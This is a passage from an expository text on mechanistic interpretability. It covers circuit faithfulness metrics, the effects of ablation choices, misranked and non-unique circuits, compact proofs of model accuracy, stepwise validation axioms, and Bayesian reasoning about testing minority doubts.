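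The model's accuracy on the task depends on what counts as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues compared only the two names, and the model favored the right one on 99,116 of 100,000 prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%, presumably because any other next word counted as a mistake.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. Each uses a score F, the average amount by which the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one. A circuit C is faithful if it scores about the same as the whole model M when researchers ablate everything outside it:

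F(C) ≈ F(M)

It is complete if the two still score about the same after researchers remove any set K of the circuit's own heads from both:

F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K)

A circuit C is minimal if every head in it matters in some circumstances. For each head v, C must contain a set K of other heads such that F(C without K) clearly differs from F(C without K and v). Later work often measures minimality by size alone. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps.

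The sets K are necessary because of backup heads. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the score, and a backup head adds 2 only when the main head is not working.

| Heads present | Whole model | Circuit with the main head only | Circuit with both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Without the main head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Without the backup head | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Without either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only the main head (second row) is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Adding the backup makes it complete. The backup passes the minimality test because removing it has an effect once the main head is gone, although removing it alone changes nothing.

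Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and *The Hydra Effect* describes it in other models. Self-repair is why ablating the main head in the example lowers the score by only 1, although the head supplied all 3 points in normal use. Networks can also be redundant without any repair. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on Llama-2 7B, where several pathways write the same answer at once, each using a different part of the text.

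Wang and colleagues reported that the three criteria supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it. The criteria don't test the roles assigned to the heads. If someone swapped the descriptions of the duplicate-token heads and the name movers, all three results would stay the same. The results therefore support a claim about which heads are involved, but not about the algorithm they carry out. Evidence for the roles has to come from other tests, such as causal scrubbing.

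### One circuit, three scores

To compare circuits, researchers usually turn faithfulness into a fraction, much like loss recovered:

(circuit's margin − empty circuit's margin) ÷ (model's margin − empty circuit's margin)

The margin is the average lead of the right answer over the best wrong one, and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reported in 2024 that faithfulness scores depend heavily on the method of ablation, and that a circuit with a good average score can still differ greatly from the model on individual inputs.

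Zhang and colleagues' results show how large the first problem can be. The same circuit of 26 heads scores 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.644 with resampling ablation and 0.906 with optimal ablation, which replaces activations with constants trained to keep the circuit's output close to the model's. The resampling score may be low partly because the replacement prompts contain three different names, so the remaining heads receive information about the wrong people instead of an average.

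A circuit's faithfulness score can change depending on what replaces the activations outside the circuit, so a claim such as "this circuit is 96% faithful" is incomplete unless it specifies the replacement. A change in the score doesn't show that the proposed steps are wrong.

### When the model makes a mistake

GPT-2 small rarely picks the wrong name, so its mistakes barely affect an average. In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues measured how often each circuit picked the same name as the model, scoring the prompts the model got right separately from the 884 it got wrong. They tested the original circuit and circuits from three automated methods: ACDC; EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients; and Edge Pruning, which trains a network to keep only some of its connections.

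| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Same answer, model right | Same answer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 26 heads | mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Original, 26 heads | resampling | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | resampling | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
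| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

A circuit that always gave the right name would match none of the model's mistakes, and a coin toss would match half. With mean ablation, the original circuit usually gives the right name when GPT-2 small doesn't, and it is better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain. The same happened with the automated circuits, although Zhang and colleagues had set all three methods to match the model's whole output, including its mistakes.

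Circuits may match a model's mistakes less often than its correct answers because mistakes are often near-ties, which any small disturbance could flip. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with correct answers that the model had given by equally small margins. On some multiple-choice science questions, the gap disappeared. One circuit in Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of all the correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, compared with 54.9% of the mistakes. On the name task, some gap remained for every circuit and every kind of ablation.

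The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain the gap either. On a harder set of science questions, Gemma-2 got 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. But on a task about completing Python documentation, one EAP-IG circuit matched more of the mistakes (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%).

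Zhang and colleagues searched for what the original circuit had left out and added 63 pairs of a head and a position. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell slightly, from 99.3% to 98.9%. The share of reproduced mistakes typically reached 29.3% with similar random additions, and 20.4% when the circuit's output was just shifted towards the repeated name.

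They then traced how the added heads made the circuit reproduce 137 of the model's mistakes that it had not reproduced before. One influence was the object in the sentence. When they replaced "bone" with "snack" in the information that the added heads took from "gave a bone to", the circuit gave the right name again in 107 of the 137 cases. When they also held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to affect how well these heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, though nobody knows which property of "bone" is responsible. The other influence came from five first-layer heads that change the information the name movers receive about the right name. Restoring this second influence alone reproduced 35 of the mistakes.

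By the definitions used so far, this is a partial error. The model still suppresses the repeated name and copies the other one, and its mistakes seem to arise when extra information disturbs those steps. The original circuit explains GPT-2 small's correct answers reasonably well but its mistakes poorly. About a quarter of the mistakes remain unexplained, and some of those could involve a different mechanism.

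### Putting circuits in the wrong order

A score can be hard to interpret and still be useful if better circuits get higher scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size. Their faithfulness score was based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They then checked how often each circuit gave the model's answer on 100 new prompts or, for one task about comparing years, how often it gave a valid answer. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

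They ran four search methods 30 times each on four tasks, including the name task. The table shows how many pairs of circuits were misranked and, in those pairs, how many percentage points worse the higher-scoring circuit did on average.

| Search method | Misranked, resampling ablation | Average loss | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
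| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

The range of 13.2% to 24.4% under resampling is less worrying than it looks because the losses are small. Each of the 100 prompts was run with three different replacement prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one percentage point means about three answers out of 300. Many of the misranked circuits must have been nearly as good as the ones they were compared with, and some of the reversals may be due to chance. The two measures can also disagree for a harmless reason, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer while a larger one may not.

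The results with zero ablation are harder to excuse. Geng and colleagues made circuits for the year-comparison task by swapping parts of a published circuit. Zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, which is worse than choosing at random, and the average loss was 25.5 points.

They also compared the true circuit with altered versions of it in one model from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known mechanisms. With zero ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of the comparisons, although it gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often on average. In those cases, a researcher who relied on the score would be led away from the right mechanism.

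Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". A circuit normally receives signals from the rest of the model. Replacing those signals changes the conditions under which the circuit works, and a worse circuit may happen to perform better as a result. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on two separate sets of prompts and restored some of the model's original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 of the pairs, the better circuit then scored higher on both sets.

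Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 combinations of signals for each pair, so their result shows that context can cause the error, but not that restoring signals gives a better score. The restored signals may also contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed on its own. Outside InterpBench, the study compares circuits by their answers, which can match even if the mechanism doesn't. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the scores are unreliable.

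### Different circuits from different runs

In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues reported a case where two searches in the same model returned different circuits, but neither circuit seemed to be wrong and the model did not seem to have two mechanisms.

The researchers gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a sequence of five words, a target word and ten distracting words, then the first five words again. The model had to produce the target. They ran ACDC three times on each of several versions of the task, which used rarer or more common words. This gave 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. In the largest model, the overlap averaged only 0.385 for circuits from the same version and 0.366 for circuits from different versions.

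But the circuits were nearly interchangeable. On data from another run of the same version, a circuit had 99.0% to 101.7% of the original accuracy. Some connections appeared in the circuit for only one version, such as the one with rare words. Adding these to the connections that all versions shared helped on the other versions 81% to 97% as much as on the version they came from. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five versions recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. These shared connections included most of the heads in the familiar induction mechanism.

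The tests could have found a difference if there had been one. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. In the six models where ablation had confirmed that different parts carried out the two rules, the same procedure detected the difference.

This study therefore doesn't show a wrong mechanism or a bad score, but it would be a mistake to treat a list of connections as a unique description of the mechanism. That there is only one mechanism is still an inference, because different algorithms can also give the same answers on new data. The inference seems fair here because the copying heads recur and activations from one version of the task worked in another.

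The study shows that a common practice is unreliable. When they score a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of a component if even one of them is in the circuit. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all versions by 85 percentage points over keeping only those connections. Someone who scored the circuit this way would think the search had found almost all of the wiring, when most of the accuracy came from connections it had rejected.

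### Three kinds of variance

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three reasons why circuits or their scores vary. One is that a search can give different results on different samples of the same kind of prompt. The paper attributes this partly to how EAP-IG estimates importance.

Suppose an input x moves from 0 to 1, and the output is y² + 0.8z, where y = x² and z = x. Freezing y at its starting value would lower the final output by 1, and freezing z would lower it by 0.8, so y matters more. EAP-IG averages the output's gradient with respect to y evenly over the path, which gives ⅔, and multiplies it by the total change in y, which is 1. It gives z a score of 0.8, so it ranks z first. It underrates y because y changes fastest near the end of the path, where the gradient is also largest. Wu and colleagues weight each stretch of the path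 by how much y changes along it, which gives the correct values of 1 and 0.8. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits their method found overlapped with each other at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. This kind of variation between samples is mostly a fault in the search for circuits.

The second kind appears when someone rephrases the prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task can be expressed in an unlimited number of templates.

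This finding is the most likely to involve different mechanisms, but low overlap alone doesn't establish that, as the 75 interchangeable circuits show. Wu and colleagues describe one prompt where a circuit from another prompt failed badly. When they patched it to encourage plural verbs, the model favoured singular ones. If such failures are common between templates and rare within them, then calling one circuit "the agreement circuit" at least overstates its scope. Swapping many circuits between templates would help settle this.

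The third kind of variance is in the scores for individual prompts, and Wu and colleagues show that it is mostly harmless. They define unfaithfulness as

|1 − circuit's effect ÷ model's effect|

where the effect is how much the output changes between two versions of a prompt, such as one with a singular subject and one with a plural. If the model's effect is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.4, the score is 0.5. If the model's effect is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 20, even though the circuit is closer to the model. In their data, the worst scores usually came from prompts where the model's own effect was close to zero. For one prompt, the score went from 0.267 with 31 connections to around 80 with a larger circuit. Such numbers are a product of the division and say little about the mechanism.

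### Counting every explanation

We can't tell from these studies how many wrong explanations would pass, because nobody can list all the explanations of a language model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues chose networks so small that they could come close to listing them all. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

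Méloux and colleagues tested two ways of finding an explanation. In the first, which they call "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit and then works out what its parts compute. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to label its neurons with logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

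In the second approach, "what-then-where", the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could carry out its steps. To test a match, she sets a variable in the algorithm to the value it has on another input, sets the matching neurons to their values on that same input, and checks whether the algorithm and the network produce the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both passed every such test, at a total of 159 different places in the network.

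As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation with the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did with the second.

### Restatements and rivals

Some of these explanations are less different than the counts suggest. Take two descriptions of XOR:

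- "At least one input is 1, and it is not true that both are."
- "At least one input is 1, and at least one is 0."

Two descriptions of a circuit can differ only in their labels. If a neuron is active only when both inputs are 1, one researcher can label its active state "both inputs are 1", and another can label its inactive state "at least one input is 0". They will agree about the result of every intervention. Méloux and colleagues left out such relabellings. But adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, so some of the 85 are probably the same mechanism with different numbers of idle connections.

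A real rival to the first description is "only the first input is 1, or only the second is". When both inputs are 1, the output is 0. We then replace the first intermediate result with its value when only the first input is 1. In the first description, that result is "at least one input is 1", which stays true, so the output stays 0. In the rival, the result is "only the first input is 1", which changes from false to true, so the output becomes 1.

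If both accounts assign this result to the same neuron, with the same values, one experiment will distinguish them. But if they assign it to different neurons, each may correctly predict the effect of changing its own. The usual test doesn't check an account's predictions about changes to the neurons in the other account. The first strategy tests even less because it runs each circuit alone, so it can't distinguish a circuit that the full network relies on from one that is merely able to produce the same answers.

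Further experiments might distinguish between some of the explanations that seem tied, and others differ only in wording. We don't know how many ties would remain. The study shows that the standard criteria accept incompatible explanations, but it doesn't show that no experiment could choose between them.

### Whether one explanation is necessary

Making the criteria stricter is one of several responses that Méloux and colleagues discuss. Preferring the smallest circuit would be the simplest extra rule, but it didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different account because it has one more neuron. They are more hopeful about a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for every state of the network and justify any omission. This would address the problem of accounts that leave out each other's neurons.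 But it would also reject many useful explanations of language models, because most of them deliberately cover only a small part of the network.

Another response is to use several kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues point to the framework that Vilas and colleagues took from cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers give explanations at several levels and try to refute them. In the studies of the name circuit, an average score, a score on mistakes, and experiments that changed the object in the sentence each revealed something different. But several tests are not much better than one if they share a weakness. Geng and colleagues found over a thousand comparisons in which the worse circuit did better on three different faithfulness scores.

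Alternatively, researchers could accept more than one explanation. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets researchers do so may be good enough. Defenders of subspace patching made a similar argument in the dispute over dormant pathways.

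This last response is the most practical, but it works only for predictions that the explanations share. If every explanation that passes the tests implies that removing a head will stop some behaviour, a researcher can rely on that prediction without choosing between them. If they imply different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, choosing one for convenience would be risky. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend a modest version of this approach, which is to repeat the search and keep the connections that most runs select.

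### From XOR to language models

We might expect fewer false explanations in a language model than in a network that computes XOR. XOR has only four possible inputs and a one-digit answer, so a circuit doesn't have to get much right to reproduce its answers. A language model has to assign probabilities to thousands of tokens in many contexts. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this idea when they trained small networks to compute several logic functions at once. The number of explanations fell as they went from one function to four, but the change after that was not statistically significant.

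On the other hand, large networks have far more parts to combine, and the number of valid circuits rose steeply with network size. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. However, telling zeros from ones is an easy task, and we can't tell from the number of circuits how many different algorithms they represent.

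Bayat Makou and colleagues present their 75 circuits as evidence that non-identifiability persists in models with more than a billion parameters. They have shown that in language models, as in tiny networks, several lists of connections can pass the same tests. But they conclude that the lists describe one computation, so they have not found the more serious kind of non-identifiability, in which two incompatible algorithms pass the same causal tests on one language model.

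The permutation networks come closest to a real case of a circuit reproducing a model's answers by the wrong mechanism. The evidence did not decide between the matrix and coset accounts until a third team worked out how the weights of different neurons fit together. Neither a faithfulness score nor a count of passing circuits uses that information. Nobody can yet analyze the weights of a large language model that thoroughly, so it may be harder there to notice when two accounts fit the evidence equally well, and harder to choose between them.

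## Can a proof show how complete an explanation is?

Wu and colleagues, the last of the three teams to explain the permutation networks, tested explanations by trying to use them to prove that a network is accurate. They took the method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024). Running a small network on every input establishes its accuracy. But someone who understands the network should know which inputs it treats alike and which parts hardly matter, and should therefore be able to guarantee most of that accuracy with less work.

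### A guaranteed minimum

The guarantee comes from a program called a verifier. It takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns a number that is never higher than the network's true accuracy. This must hold even if the explanation is false, so nobody can get a high guarantee just by asserting a high number.

Two verifiers work without any explanation of the network. One always returns zero, which is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy but useless. The other returns the exact accuracy by running the network on every input, which is impossible for any network with a realistic number of inputs. Researchers judge the verifiers in between by how close they get to the true accuracy (the tightness of the bound) and how much computation they need. The record of that computation makes up most of the proof, so a fast verifier gives a compact proof.

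Wu and colleagues' verifier works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one.
3. Find an upper limit on how much of that margin the real network could lose.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

Here is how that works for two input pairs, with made-up logits.

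| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer's logit in the idealised network | 10 | 10 |
| Highest wrong logit in the idealised network | 7 | 7 |
| Margin | 3 | 3 |
| Amount by which the right answer's logit is lower in the real network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most that any wrong logit could differ in the real network | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Error bound | 2 | 4 |

For pair 1, the real network gives the right answer a score of 9.5 and can't give any wrong answer more than 8.5, so it must be correct. For pair 2, a wrong answer could score as high as 10.5. Its actual score might be 7.2, in which case the network is correct here too, but the verifier can't count the pair as correct without that information. If these were the only two inputs, the guaranteed accuracy would be 50%.

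A more accurate explanation makes the idealised network more like the real one, which lowers the error bound and lets the verifier count more inputs. An explanation can also save time by revealing a symmetry. In an idealised permutation network built from Wu and colleagues' account, changing the inputs only changes which answer gets which logit. The margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, so the verifier can find it by running the idealised network once.

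The verifier also has to avoid comparing all 120 logits for every pair. Let h be the list of the real network's 128 activations, U its output weights, and h′ and U′ the idealised versions. Then no logit can differ between the two networks by more than

‖U − U′‖ · ‖h‖ + ‖U′‖ · ‖h − h′‖ + largest difference in bias

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the list as a vector, and for the output weights the verifier uses the answer whose list is longest. One calculation per pair now covers every answer. The result is somewhat pessimistic, because multiplying two lists gives the full product of their lengths only if they point in exactly the same direction, and errors seldom align that way.

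### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. The models had to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time that number increases by one, so if the two largest numbers are 31 and 30 and the others are much smaller, 31 gets about 77% of the attention. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers in a list are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists.

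One group of proofs uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. For the list 12, 40, 5, 30, the verifier checks lists with the same largest and last numbers but only one other value, such as 12, 40, 12, 30 and 5, 40, 5, 30. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original list right, because a mixture of 12 and 5 can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

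Faster proofs use the worst case for each part of the model separately and add the results, even if those worst cases never occur together. Suppose one part contributes 0 for one group of inputs and 10 for another, while a second part contributes within 1 of 10 for the first group and within 1 of 0 for the second. Together they always contribute at least 9, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and −1, guarantees only −1. Someone who knows that the second part varies mainly between the two groups can add its average for each group to the first part's contribution, which gives 10 in both groups, and apply the worst case only to the remaining ±1. The guaranteed minimum is then 9.

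| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Faster than cubic, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Quadratic approximations of attention and of the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

The effect of the averaging trick is good evidence for the method, since knowing more about the model doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation. Across models, the bound from the same kind of proof also tended to be tighter when attention came closer to depending only on the size of the numbers. In the clearest case, this difference in attention accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

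But the percentages don't measure how complete the explanation is. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% and the faster one 70.2%, although the faster one uses more of the explanation. A bound is hard to interpret without knowing how much computation the proof needs, so it is fairest to compare the bounds that different explanations give for similar amounts of computation.

A proof saves the most computation for long lists. For lists of 20 numbers, running the model on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4% on average.

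The proofs also showed where the explanation was incomplete. Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for checking the copying step and had to multiply out its matrices in full. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the model copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. The statement "It copies the number it attends to" is true but doesn't explain how.

### Small errors that add up

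The main obstacle to compact proofs is error that has no known pattern. Suppose each of 128 neurons differs from its idealised version by enough to change a logit by 0.1. If the changes are as likely to be positive as negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1.1. A proof has to cover the case where they all have the same sign, which gives 12.8. With several layers, the worst cases multiply. If each layer could triple an incoming error, ten layers could turn an error of 0.001 into 59.

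Gross and colleagues found this in their one-layer models. The matrix that determines attention is a product of smaller matrices, and a very simple approximation of the whole product has only a small error. When they instead approximated each smaller matrix and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

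They argue that such difficulties are difficulties in understanding networks, so a failed proof correctly indicates that something is missing. This seems right for the copying step but less convincing for noise, because they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up. If so, an explanation could include everything worth knowing about a network and still give a poor bound. One remedy they suggest is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would be more informative but not certain.

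Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. (Jaburi also worked on the permutation proofs.) The method measures simplicity by the time needed to check the proof, so no one has to decide what counts as one entity. But in 2025 they still described getting useful bounds for much larger models, whose neurons store many features at once and so add more noise, as an open problem.

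### Bounds for the permutation networks

Wu and colleagues built one verifier from the coset account and another from their own, and ran both on 100 networks trained on S₅.

| Verifier | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| The same, on the 55% of networks that fit it | 91.7% | not reported separately |

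Most bounds were close to either 100% or zero, so the mean of 50.4% does not describe a typical network. The 55% of networks that fit the account had a mean bound of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the other networks added essentially nothing to the overall mean. Wu and colleagues identified many of the networks that didn't fit by examining those with poor bounds, so the 91.7% partly reflects selection. The 50.4% is the better guide to how well the account works for a newly trained network.

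The verifier was only about three times as fast, a smaller gain than the theory might suggest. In principle, the work grows with the square of the group's size instead of the cube, and S₅ has 120 elements. The 0.75 seconds also leaves out the time needed to find the explanation and covers only checking it. An automatic procedure labelled each neuron, and because one step was unreliable, the researchers ran it several times and kept the labels that gave the best bound, which can't make a guarantee false.

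The zeros for their own account came mostly from the 45 networks in which the vector *a* varies between neurons or some pairs of vectors from the ρ-set are missing. Running the idealised network only once is not a valid shortcut for those networks. Where *a* varied, it still stayed within a two-dimensional space, which suggests a further pattern that nobody has explained. Where pairs were missing, Wu and colleagues suspect that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as neurons in the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

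The problem could easily have gone unnoticed without the proofs, because each neuron in these networks still showed both patterns the earlier teams had found. Until someone works out how the neurons together produce the right answer, we can't tell whether the account is partly or fundamentally wrong about these networks.

Even in the networks that fit, the guarantee covers only accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of turning it into a limit on the loss, which also reflects how confident the network is, and neither gave a useful result.

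### What a bound of zero means

The coset account got a zero in the table because of what it leaves unspecified, not because all of it is wrong. Neurons in these networks do respond to cosets, and the account's central step survives in the corrected circuit for the standard irrep.

The verifier built the idealised network by replacing each neuron's input weights with their averages over cosets. The account gives little detail about the exact output weights, so the verifier had to use unfavourable values for them. The resulting margins were positive but much smaller than the error bounds. The account also omits the bias, so Wu and colleagues trained networks without one to give the account a better chance, but it still scored zero.

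They acknowledge that some of the verifier's worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. Turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement, and a more skilful translation might have kept more of what is true in the account. A bound of zero therefore shows only that one attempt to use an explanation failed, whereas a tight bound from a fast verifier is hard to get by luck. With interventions, failure tends to be more informative than success. A wrong prediction counts strongly against an explanation, but the coset account passed interventions that networks without any cosets to detect also passed.

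A tight bound still doesn't confirm every claim in an explanation. Take the mistaken account of Network B, which says that the network adds a difference to *a*. The formulas

(a + b)/2 + ½ReLU(a − b) + ½ReLU(b − a) and a + ReLU(b − a)

are equal for all *a* and *b*. A verifier that used this identity could guarantee perfect accuracy for Network B with very little work, although the account gets the steps wrong. Wu and colleagues' verifier is stricter because it compares the idealised network with the real one neuron by neuron. How much a bound supports an account of the steps therefore depends on how the verifier uses the account.

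### Checking every step

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) test the steps directly. They divide a network into stages and write the explanation as a program with the same number of stages. For each stage, the researcher has to supply two translators. One converts the network's activations into the explanation's terms, such as "this clause is *x* or *y*", and the other converts those terms back into activations. The explanation has to satisfy four axioms.

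| Axiom | Test |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the network and the explanation from the start to a given stage. Their states should match after translation. |
| Component equivalence | Give one stage of the explanation the network's own state from the stage before. Its result should match the network's next state. |
| Prefix replaceability | Replace all the network's stages up to a given point with the explanation's. The final answer should stay the same. |
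| Component replaceability | Replace only one stage. The final answer should stay the same. |

Each axiom has an error term, ε, which is the share of inputs on which the match may fail. Researchers estimate ε from a sample, which takes much less work than a proof but doesn't give certainty. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for ε.

The prefix tests are necessary because errors can build up here too. If each of ten stages fails on a different 5% of inputs, every stage looks good alone, but the whole explanation could fail on half of all inputs. With twenty such stages, it could fail on every input.

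Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true or false to its variables makes every clause true. Each formula had ten clauses, such as "*x* or not *y*", and up to five variables. The model was right 99.76% of the time. According to their explanation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer then test it against the 32 possible assignments. The model answers "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is strongly active.

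The parsing stage matched on every test formula, giving an ε of 0.004%, when "*x* or *y*" counted as the same clause as "*y* or *x*". If the order mattered, ε was 84.9%. Replacing this stage changed the model's answer on about 4.2% of formulas.

The paper compares two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron becomes active if any choice on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which also let some choices make a neuron less active.

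| Error term | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| States of the 34 neurons don't match | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Answer changes when the explanation replaces everything up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

Someone who looked only at the model's answers would choose the simple description, even though it is clearly worse at predicting what the neurons do. Palumbo and colleagues argue that causal scrubbing and causal abstraction share this weakness because in practice both mostly compare outputs. The figures for neuron states look worse than they are, because a formula counts as a failure if even one of the 34 neurons is wrong.

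The translators also affect the results. To get the low figures in the last row, the researchers had to set active neurons well above the threshold for counting a neuron as active. Without that higher setting, the answer changed on 13.5% of formulas with the simple description and 24.9% with the decision trees.

The choice of what counts as a match mattered even more when Palumbo and colleagues tested Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition. According to that explanation, the disputed stage produces cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at five frequencies. Palumbo and colleagues found a perfect match when they counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that came afterwards. When they instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place, ε was 100%.

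That failure is not very surprising, because Nanda and colleagues found that 2% to 7% of the variance in these quantities was unexplained. That means typical errors of 0.1 to 0.2, so ten rounded numbers would rarely all agree. But the perfect match is also weak evidence about the disputed stage, because it mainly shows that the deviations don't affect the answer. The test couldn't show how the attention and the ReLU layer's input combine *a* and *b*, because it treated them as a single stage.

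With suitable translators, even the mistaken account of Network B satisfies all four axioms. The network's internal state consists of a midpoint *m* and two ReLU values, *r* = ReLU(a − b) and *s* = ReLU(b − a). One translator computes *a* as m + ½r − ½s and takes the difference to be *s*, and these values always match the account. The other converts *a* and *s* back into a midpoint of a + ½s and ReLU values of 0 and *s*, from which the network produces the right output. Setting the ReLU units to zero still exposes the mistake, so the example supports the view of Palumbo and colleagues that the axioms are necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

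## When does a minority doubt deserve a test?

A doubt held by only a few researchers deserves a test if it predicts a different result from the accepted explanation, and if the harm from relying on a wrong explanation would far outweigh the effort of running the experiment. The number of people who share the doubt matters less, because researchers who agree have often looked at the same evidence.

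### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose three researchers each run an experiment on a network, and each gets a result that is three times as likely if the accepted explanation is true as if its rival is true. If the experiments are independent, the results together favour the accepted explanation by 27 to 1. But if one researcher runs an experiment and the other two only read her paper, all three may end up equally convinced, although the evidence favours the explanation by only 3 to 1.

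Bayes' rule says how much a result should change the odds between two explanations:

new odds = old odds × P(result | accepted) ÷ P(result | rival)

If the accepted explanation has a probability of 0.9 and its rival 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the accepted one. Results that are equally probable under both explanations don't change those odds, however many there are. The logits of the permutation networks were evidence of this kind, since the matrix and coset explanations fitted them equally well.

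Suppose a discriminating test gives a result that had a probability of 0.1 under the accepted explanation and 0.9 under the rival.

| Evidence | Accepted explanation | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 results that both predict equally well | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One discriminating test that favours the rival | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two independent tests that favour the rival | 0.1 | 0.9 |
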